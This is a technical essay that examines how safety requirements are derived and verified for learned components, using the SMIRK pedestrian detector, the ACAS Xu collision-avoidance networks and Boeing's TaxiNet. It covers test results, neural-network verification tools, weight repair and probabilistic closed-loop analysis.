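The safety requirement for the whole system is that emergency braking begins if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This differs from what people on the road want, which is not to be hit. To connect the two, the engineers have to assume that a car that starts braking at that moment will stop in time, or at least slow down enough.

A hazard workshop identified two ways to violate the requirement. If the system misses a pedestrian, the result can be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The team then turned each half of "if and only if" into a requirement on the learned component:

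- "If": the component identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds.
- "Only if": the component rejects false-positive input that does not resemble the training data.

The first step replaces "imminent" with "within four seconds". The team took this number from an earlier research system, on which they also based SMIRK's architecture, and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. This step also assumes that the radar reports every pedestrian in time.

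The second requirement is narrower than the half it replaces. A scarecrow that looks like the pedestrians in the training data is a false positive that does resemble them, so the car could brake for it without violating the component requirement. The derivation works only if nothing except pedestrians looks like a pedestrian. (The ODD, as the paper summarises it, contains no objects other than the one pedestrian. Read strictly, it makes this requirement trivially satisfied, but the team sensibly tested it with cones and cubes anyway.)

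"All valid scenarios" is a universal claim, and the next step gives it up. For objects with a time to collision below four seconds, the team set six targets:

1. The component identifies pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%.
2. It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
3. It produces at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 m.
4. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten images per second, it misses no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image.
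5. It places pedestrians within 80 m no more than 50 cm from their true position.
6. It processes at least ten images per second.

The 93% comes from Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), who use it only as an example of a performance requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Hawkins and colleagues want system requirements to state explicitly how much risk is acceptable. They also warn that developers generally can't measure risk on a model directly and have to translate it into measures such as a detection rate. Nobody had quantified the acceptable risk for SMIRK. Its system requirement gives no tolerable number of collisions, and Borg and colleagues did not calculate the 93% from one.

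The detection targets apply up to 80 m, which fits the rest of the chain fairly well. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 m in four seconds, so the radar raises the alarm for a standing pedestrian at about that distance. Somebody who runs towards the car at almost 15 km/h can trigger the alarm at about 94 m, beyond the range of the targets, but the distance between them falls to 80 m only 0.6 seconds later.

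### Requirements on the data

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that machine learning developers usually assume the data already exist, whereas safety engineers first have to specify what data to collect. The SMIRK team wrote 20 data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, every image must show a road from a vehicle's perspective, the distances to pedestrians must range from 10 to 100 m, and the box marking a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

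Meeting such requirements doesn't establish that the detector will reach its targets. Hawkins and colleagues ask only that these requirements make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the safety requirements. A particular model has to be tested to find out whether it does.

The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team ran the same 616 scenarios with each. The team used three figures for development (a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes) and kept the other five for testing. This makes the tests stricter, because the detector was not trained on those five figures. But it also means that the training images include no child or construction worker. One of the data requirements is to represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD, and the collection meets it only if the test images are counted.

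The fourth target, on consecutive images, has no data requirement. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) permits this, because it requires only that a model requirement, a data requirement or both cover each demand a subsystem makes of its learned component. As a result of the omission, the team recorded every image sequence from a stationary car, although the detector is needed in a moving one.

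Most of SMIRK's data requirements are adapted from earlier ones for pedestrian crossings. Heyn and colleagues instead derive theirs from a diagram of causes and effects. In their example from Siemens, a broken fan blade makes an electric motor vibrate and may also impair its cooling, so a model could learn to mistake vibration for a cooling fault. They therefore require training data from motors that vibrate but cool properly. A similar exercise for SMIRK might have drawn attention to clothing, because everyone in its training images is dressed for the office or for leisure.

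### A safety case in place of a proof

In the handbrake example, R followed from D and S by substitution. There is no such proof that a network with millions of weights meets a requirement about pedestrians, so Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

AMLAS sets out that argument in six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts. At each stage, the engineers state a claim and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The top claim is that the learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its operating environment. The claims below it include that the engineers derived the component's requirements correctly, that the data are sufficient, and that the model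 passes tests on images its developers never used.

The engineers also have to write down their assumptions, much as Jackson wanted them written into D. One assumption is that the requirements allocated to the component are the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues place the argument for this assumption outside AMLAS, in the safety case for the whole system.

A safety case is weaker than an entailment because the links between its claims depend on people's judgement. In SMIRK, the claim that the component's requirements capture the vehicle's requirement rests on workshops and a formal inspection of the requirements document. If the inspectors overlooked something, the car could be unsafe even if every claim about the detector were true. But a sceptic can say exactly which claim to doubt, and why. Even though SMIRK runs in a simulator, Borg and colleagues report that their industry partners were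 highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

Standards for road vehicles now call for arguments of this kind. ISO 21448, which covers harm caused by the limits of a function, requires a manufacturer to show the absence of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer tests known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and estimates how likely a vehicle is to meet those that remain. Because each manufacturer has to decide what evidence is enough, the SMIRK team combined the standard with AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles published in 2024, covers safety requirements for the learned function, data quality, protective measures in the architecture, and the evidence for an assurance argument. Neither document specifies a detection rate that would make a car safe.

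How to derive a component threshold from a system requirement is still a research question. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) lists specifying traceable requirements systematically among the most significant challenges. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why assurance arguments for autonomous systems remain uncertain and proposes extensions to conventional methods. It claims only that these extensions, together, may go some way towards closing the gaps.

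### The measured results

Engineers who had not helped train the model tested it on 208,884 images. The images showed three figures that the model had never seen (a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker) as well as cubes and pyramids. The table gives the results for the detector alone and with the check on unfamiliar objects.

| Target | Detector alone | With the check |
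|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m: at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m: at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, below the limit of 50 cm. In the system tests, the component took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, which corresponds to about 19 images per second.

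Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. But the fourth target, as written, allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and they tested it against a limit of 3%. The paper does not explain the change. With the check switched on, the component meets the 3% limit but not the required 1%.

The detector alone produces twice as many false positives as the target allows. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to meet the target on the development data, where the only object other than a pedestrian was a cylinder, and the detector later mistook pyramids for pedestrians. Some of the other false positives are harmless. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the area they cover together, so a loosely drawn box around a distant child counts as a false positive even though braking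 for the child would be right.

The accuracy figures understate the detector's performance because the team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. SMIRK's detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that showed one within 80 m, or 98.0% with the check.

### The out-of-distribution check

A detector's test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, so SMIRK has an out-of-distribution check meant to reject detections on other inputs. The check is a run-time guard, which means it controls whether the car may use a model's output during operation. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on images of pedestrians, so it reconstructs them well and unfamiliar objects badly. If the mean squared error of the reconstruction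 exceeds 0.004, SMIRK discards the detection. The check rejected every geometric shape in both test sets, and the car never braked for one in the system tests.

The team first fed the whole camera image to the autoencoder. This showed promise for recognising nightfall and heavy fog, but a cone takes up so little of the image that it hardly affected the reconstruction error. The team therefore switched to feeding it only the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. The final version checks whether that object resembles the training data, and is probably much less useful for detecting that the car has left its ODD.

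When the check rejects an object, SMIRK leaves braking to the driver. This is the right response to a cone, but if the object is a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes, SMIRK relies on the driver paying attention. Within 80 m, the check discarded 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, which raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. All the discarded detections were within 50 m of the car, where there is the least time to brake.

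Of those 2,762 detections, 2,546 showed the construction worker. Over all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for him and from 74 to 87 for the woman. Since each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, about a third of the pedestrian images within 50 m must show him, which puts his miss rate there at nearly 9%. The component meets the 7% target on average but not for him, although it is also required to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance.

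Borg and colleagues analyse children separately, as the most troublesome group, and show that the component meets its targets for them within 80 m. They do not analyse the worker separately or explain why the check rejected him, though his clothes are an obvious possible cause. He is also the only figure in the group that the results label "male pedestrians", so that group's results provide little evidence about men in general.

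The evidence against ghost braking has a similar weakness. It comes from simulated spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in front of an otherwise empty field. Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that a simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, so the non-pedestrian examples have very little variety.

### From single images to collisions

The weakest step in the derivation is the one from a detection rate per image to a car that stops in time. A car that approaches a standing pedestrian at 70 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 24 m to stop, and the radar raises the alarm at 78 m. The detector therefore has 2.8 seconds, or about 28 images, before it is too late to brake, and one accepted detection is enough to trigger braking.

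The 7% target alone implies almost nothing about collisions, because it allows misses to be either scattered or clustered. The car would hit almost nobody if the misses were scattered, but if they were clustered it could hit up to seven pedestrians in a hundred unless the driver brakes.

SMIRK's results show that its misses are not independent. The detector alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of images within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about three of the roughly 152,000 five-image sequences would have contained two or more. The team counted 201 such sequences, about 70 times as many. With the check switched on, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses, compared with the 0.37% expected if misses were independent.

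Many of the detector's clusters of misses may be harmless. It missed 165 pedestrians within 50 m and 165 who were touching the edge of the image, so these are very probably the same cases. Somebody who walks into view from the side is hard to detect for a few images and easy to detect soon afterwards, and that delay matters only if the person is already close to the car.

The clusters that the check adds are more worrying because of a rule the team calls "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". After SMIRK rejects an object once, it ignores that object in all later images. This keeps a cone from having 28 chances to be mistaken for a pedestrian, but it also means that if the check wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first image, the other 27 images can't correct the mistake.

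The fourth target is the only one that deals with clusters, and it doesn't limit their length. A component could meet it and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred from the first image to the last.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of parameter values occurred at least once. It then ran each scenario again with random changes of up to 10%. The car braked as required in all 50 runs. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if the scenarios had been drawn at random from real operation, a system that fails to brake for one pedestrian in twenty would pass all 50 tests about 8% of the time. Only four of the 25 scenarios include the construction worker.

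In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian even though it started to brake as soon as the radar raised the alarm. One pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and braking reduced the speed at impact to 3.1 m/s. The other ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s at impact. SMIRK satisfied its system requirement both times, because that requirement is about when to brake.

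The second collision is odd, since the two were about one second apart and one second of full braking should have reduced the speed by several metres per second. The published results give a delay of zero between the alarm and the braking, but not the time of the alarm. A late alarm would explain the impact speed, and in that case the assumption about the radar failed while the detector worked.

A requirement stated per pedestrian would relate more closely to collisions than one stated per image. It could limit the share of pedestrians for whom the system has no accepted detection while braking can still prevent a collision. The verification data contain 1,848 scenarios with a pedestrian, enough for a useful first estimate, but the team would have to record them again from a moving car so that the pedestrian grows in the image as fast as on the road.

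## ACAS Xu: properties proved of a network and safety of the aircraft

The SMIRK team could only measure how often its detector succeeds, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Some trained networks have only a few inputs, each a physical quantity such as distance or speed. Engineers can write a universal contract for such a network, and a program can sometimes prove that the network satisfies it for infinitely many inputs. Much of the research on such proofs has used a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

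### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned version of ACAS X, a planned successor to the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry. Its designers treated each encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty, calculated the best advice for many situations, and stored the results in a lookup table. The table is more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype whose networks need less than 3 MB.

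The table gives engineers a reference output for each of its entries, and the developers of a stop-sign classifier have no such table. But real encounters fall between the entries, so the table is not a complete specification. According to Katz and colleagues, the networks can sometimes do better than the table because their scores vary continuously.

The ownship is the aircraft that carries ACAS Xu, and the intruder is the other aircraft. The system has seven inputs:

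- ρ: the distance between the two aircraft, in feet
- θ: the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ: the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own and v_int: the speeds of the ownship and the intruder, in feet per second
- τ: the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev: the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turns at 3 degrees per second).

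The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden nodes in six layers. Each hidden node adds up weighted values from the layer before it and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero.

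### Properties of a single advisory

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, all of the form "if the inputs lie in this region, the output has this feature". Property φ3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

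The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. A network that satisfies φ3 advises some turn in every such situation.

Property φ8 concerns only the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and a τ of 100 seconds:

If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200, then "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest score.

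Here the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. The aircraft will stay vertically separated for well over a minute. There is no good reason for the system to start a different turn.

Both properties are universal contracts in Burton's sense, where the region is the assumption (A) and the condition on the scores is the guarantee (G). Tests can refute them but cannot prove them, because each region contains infinitely many inputs. A proof has to use the network's weights as premises, which a computer can do.

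### How Reluplex proves or refutes a property

To check φ3, the program Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region at which the score of "clear of conflict" is the lowest of the five or tied for lowest. Finding one disproves φ3, and showing that none exists proves it.

The network is linear apart from its ReLUs, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve large sets of linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU has two linear cases, since its output is either zero or equal to its input. With 300 ReLU nodes, a solver that tried every combination of cases would have 2³⁰⁰ to check. Reluplex avoids most of this work by allowing the values it assigns to a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and correcting them later.

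Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input x goes to one hidden node, −x goes to another, and the output y is the sum of the two nodes' outputs. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex solves it in four steps:

1. It sets every value to 0. This makes y too small, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Because y has to equal the sum of the hidden outputs, it raises the first node's output to 0.5.
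3. The first node now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which violates the ReLU, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second node's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as the ReLU requires.

Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

If x were limited to at most 0.4, the first node's output could be at most 0.4 and the second's would be 0, so y could never reach 0.5. Reluplex derives such bounds as it works, and a contradiction between them shows that there is no solution. If it has corrected the same ReLU five times without success, it splits the problem into the ReLU's two cases and examines both. To prove a property, it has to reach a contradiction in every case. The bounds from a split often settle other ReLUs too, and after splits on about 10% of the nodes, the rest often needed no splitting.

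Reluplex proved φ3 for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested that property, in just under eight hours altogether. It refuted φ8 after about eleven hours by finding a counterexample, an input at which the network's output also differs from the lookup table's. The researchers had seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to remove it by retraining. Reluplex ran out of time on φ7, which requires that one network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

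Property φ2, by contrast, was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but accepting the behaviour means giving up the guarantee without changing the networks.

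Checking such properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It tracks the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a sound result.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

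Newer tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams took part and ranks thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

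α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower bounds on what each node can produce over the whole input region, and carries these bounds through to the output. If even the worst output within the bounds satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. Graphics processors can do much of this work in parallel.

ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, alongside far larger networks such as the image classifier VGG16 and a vision transformer. The rules allow at most six hours in total for all the problems in a benchmark. Reluplex had taken about 110 hours to prove one property, φ1, for 41 of the ACAS Xu networks, and had run out of time on the other four.

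Each tool's score on a benchmark is relative to the best competitor's, so the ranking doesn't measure how much the tools can prove. A tool could win by solving a third of the problems if the others solved fewer. A proof about a large network may also cover only a small region. A typical competition problem is to determine whether small changes to one image can alter its label, whereas φ8 covers every distance up to ten nautical miles. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

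They also tightened the rules on rounding errors. In earlier years, a counterexample could lie outside the input region by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the region. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample could not overrule another tool's proof.

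Many tools assume exact real arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer runs the network with rounded numbers, so some borderline cases remain. The S in such a proof is therefore a slightly idealised version of the S in operation.

The competition's original format could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. Such properties matter a good deal for aircraft, since an encounter can last minutes and ACAS Xu issues a new advisory every second. The format's developers released a more expressive version in 2026, and every benchmark in the main track supports it.

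### Why these properties do not keep aircraft apart

ACAS Xu is required to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count this requirement as violated if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when τ is zero, which is the usual definition of a near mid-air collision in this field.

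In φ3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the network's advice comes far too late even though it satisfies φ3.

Property φ5 requires one of the networks for a τ of zero to advise "strong right" when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. By Bak and Tran's definition, every situation in that region is already a near mid-air collision. Reluplex proved φ5 too. Such properties help catch gross errors in training, but proving them cannot show that aircraft stay apart.

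Moving the regions further out would not be enough. φ3 rules out "clear of conflict" but permits a turn in either direction, even one that leads into the intruder's path. A second later, the system calculates a new advisory from the updated distance, angles and previous advisory, possibly with a different network. If it alternated between left and right turns, every advisory would satisfy φ3, but the ownship would stay close to its original course.

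The requirement concerns this closed loop, in which each advisory affects how the aircraft moves and so changes the next inputs. To derive the requirement from properties of single advisories, engineers need domain assumptions about how both aircraft move and an argument that covers the whole encounter. They could, for example, identify a set of safe situations and prove that the advice in each keeps the aircraft within the set for the next second. Katz and colleagues recognised the gap and suggested combining their method with existing work on input regions where no collision can occur.

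### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the closed loop is safe under favorable assumptions. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the sensors are perfect. A real system would have to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

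Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of situations, so the researchers can find out what the network does in each by running it. They start from the near mid-air collisions and work backwards one second at a time. At each step, they look for the situations from which some advisory would have led to the current one, and keep those in which the network issues that advisory. The search ends when no earlier situation remains or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the latter case, they have found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

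They divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute. When they replayed such encounters without the rounding, the original networks also produced near mid-air collisions. These collisions are all valid violations, because the speeds and distances are within the ranges the networks were built for.

In one encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. They are more concerned about another encounter, in which the intruder approaches from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. The system advises a turn that brings the ownship back into the path. In a third, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as θ jumps from −π to π. Both values describe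 the same direction, directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran then narrowed the domain assumptions and proved that the system with rounding is safe if the ownship always flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, so very few unmanned aircraft would meet this assumption. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

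Even within its narrow domain, the proof does not cover the original networks without rounding. It also checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the entire 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks.

A manufacturer could remove the first limit by changing the system architecture so that the aircraft itself does the rounding. Bak and Tran expect this to make the controller slightly worse and the analysis much easier. They note that the result would behave like a large lookup table, the form ACAS Xu originally took.

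Near mid-air collisions were rare in random simulation, however. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 in 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, drawn evenly from the whole operating range. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, they found about one in 20 million. The system might still pass under the probabilistic reading, but these figures can't establish that because real encounters are not spread evenly over all speeds and angles.

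It makes sense to use probabilities here because no advice can guarantee separation from a faster intruder that deliberately pursues the ownship. Earlier evaluations therefore drew their encounters from statistical models of real flights and compared the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. This comparison can hide harm, because a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes ten scores well even though the aircraft in those ten would have been safe without it. The encounter with the intruder behind the ownship shows that this concern is real.

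### Repairing the weights

When a property such as φ8 fails, engineers can retrain the network with the counterexample added to its data, but this may remove that counterexample and create others. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) instead gives a method for calculating new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy the property in a chosen region.

Each weight in a ReLU network helps determine which nodes are active for a given input and also affects the values that active nodes pass on. A small change to a weight can switch nodes on or off, so its effect on the output is hard to calculate.

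Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects with two copies of the network. The first determines which nodes are active, and the second calculates the output using that pattern. The copies start with the same weights, so together they behave like the original. The repair changes only one layer of the second copy, so for any input the pattern of active nodes stays the same and the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. A standard linear programming solver can then find the smallest change that meets the requirements.

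The method also works for infinitely many inputs. In an example from the paper, a small network has one input x, and its output has to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Before the repair, the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5, and −1 at both x = 1 and x = 1.5. It follows straight lines between these points. If the repair changes one particular weight by Δ, the outputs become:

- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ
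- at x = 1: −1 − Δ
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ

With Δ = −0.2, the outputs at the three points are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which are all within the limits. The pattern of active nodes has not changed, so the output still follows straight lines between these points and stays within the limits for every x in the range.

If the calculation finds a solution, the property holds everywhere in the chosen region, and no smaller change to that layer would achieve this. If there is no solution, changing that layer alone cannot repair the network. The guarantee covers only that region, and a small change to the weights can still have a large effect outside it.

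Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this damage on an image classifier that correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images but only 18.6% of 752 difficult ones. Their repair made it classify all 752 correctly. In the layer where the repair did least harm, it reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Further training on the difficult images also made the classifier get all of them right, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at least 13 points. For two of the ten layers, they used their method to prove that no repair was possible.

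They also repaired the ACAS Xu network that violates φ8, but only on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space that contained violations. The method has to find every region in which the network is linear, and for networks of this size existing techniques could do this only in two dimensions, while φ8 covers five. The repair took 21 seconds and made the network satisfy φ8 at every point of those slices.

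Outside the slices, the repaired network was tested on 5,466 inputs at which the original network had violated φ8. It gave acceptable advice at 5,176 of them and still violated φ8 at 290, so the property remains false. It was also still right at another 5,466 inputs where the original network had been right. This is good evidence that the repair did little harm, but it is again satisfaction measured on test inputs, and the proof covers only the slices.

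These tests measure correct advisories, not safe encounters, so they do not establish whether the repair makes aircraft safer. A repaired network's better advice at one moment may lead the ownship into a situation where one of the other 44 networks gives bad advice. Engineers would have to analyse the closed loop again after any repair.

### Whether repeated repair comes to an end

Engineers can also alternate between verification and repair. A verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers adjust the weights so that the network satisfies the property on all counterexamples found so far, and the verifier searches again. If it finds no more, the property holds in the whole region. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, investigate whether this process always stops.

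Whether repair ends depends partly on which counterexample the verifier returns. In one of their examples, a model with a single weight w calculates w − x. Its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair keeps w as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is w = 1. A verifier that always returns the worst violation returns x = 1, and one repair is enough. But a verifier may return any violation it finds. If it returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2 in ever smaller steps, each repair raises w just enough to deal with the latest counterexample, so w never exceeds 1/2 and the process never ends.

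Boetius and colleagues prove that the process stops for linear models whose input region has flat sides, if each step uses the worst counterexample. The worst violations of such a model are always at corners of the region, which has finitely many. A similar argument works for single ReLU nodes. They also construct a case in which the process can go on forever for neural networks with an unlimited input region.

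ACAS Xu falls between the cases these results cover. Its input regions are bounded, but a network's worst violation can be anywhere inside a region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that repair always stops in this case.

The experiments by Boetius and colleagues, which included 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks, were more encouraging than the theory. Some repairs failed, but verifiers that returned the first counterexample they found caused no particular difficulty. On the ACAS Xu networks, these verifiers usually led to a finished repair sooner than verifiers that searched for the worst counterexample, although they often needed more rounds. Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the repair process stops in practice when the theory does not guarantee that it will.

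## TaxiNet: the probability that an aircraft stays on the taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental network that Boeing developed to help aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. Its input is a camera image, whereas the ACAS Xu networks take a few physical quantities. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft.

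A TaxiNet input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. No formula over those numbers defines which images show a taxiway from three metres to the right of its centre line, so a contract such as "for every image taken three metres to the right, the estimate is about three metres" has no precise "if" part. Engineers therefore cannot state, let alone prove, universal satisfaction for such a network at the level of images.

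The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to steer back. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft violates each requirement.

### A table in place of the camera and the network

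The analysis divides the aircraft's possible positions into five bands. The centre band extends 1.6 m to either side of the taxiway's centreline. On each side, an inner band runs from 1.6 to 4.8 m and an outer band from 4.8 to 8 m. The heading is classed as straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline), left or right.

They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known, and counted how often each true state led to each estimate. Machine learning developers call such a table a confusion matrix. This is the one for the heading:

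| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (state 0) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left (state 1) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right (state 2) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is correct with probability 4,748 ÷ 7,035 = 0.675. It is "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A second matrix gives the corresponding probabilities for the position.

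These probabilities replace the camera, the weather and the network in the analysis. The analysts don't need to look inside the network, and the size of the table depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network. But the table reflects only the aircraft's true state and the resulting estimate, so the analysis treats two images from the same band as interchangeable, even if one shows dry asphalt at noon and the other a wet surface at dusk.

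### How wrong estimates move the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues combine the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. At each step, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right. A turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one band sideways and leaves it pointing in that direction, and a turn the other way straightens it. If every estimate were right, an aircraft that started on the line would stay there, so all the risk in this model comes from wrong estimates.

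The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called PRISM calculates the probability of reaching an error state by taking every possible path into account, so it doesn't have to simulate a sample of runs. The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading. It can leave the taxiway in three moves, and the likeliest way is this:

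1. With probability 0.266, the controller turns right, usually because the estimated heading is "left". The aircraft is now in the inner band on the right and points right.
2. It should turn left. With probability 0.199, the controller goes straight instead, because the estimates are "centred and straight" or "on the right but pointing left". The aircraft rolls on into the outer band.
3. With probability 0.172, the controller makes the same mistake again, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

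Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.91%. The corresponding path on the left adds less than 0.01%, because TaxiNet rarely makes mistakes when the aircraft points left. The probability that the heading exceeds 35 degrees within the same three moves is about 1.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues present their results as graphs, but these figures follow from their published model code.

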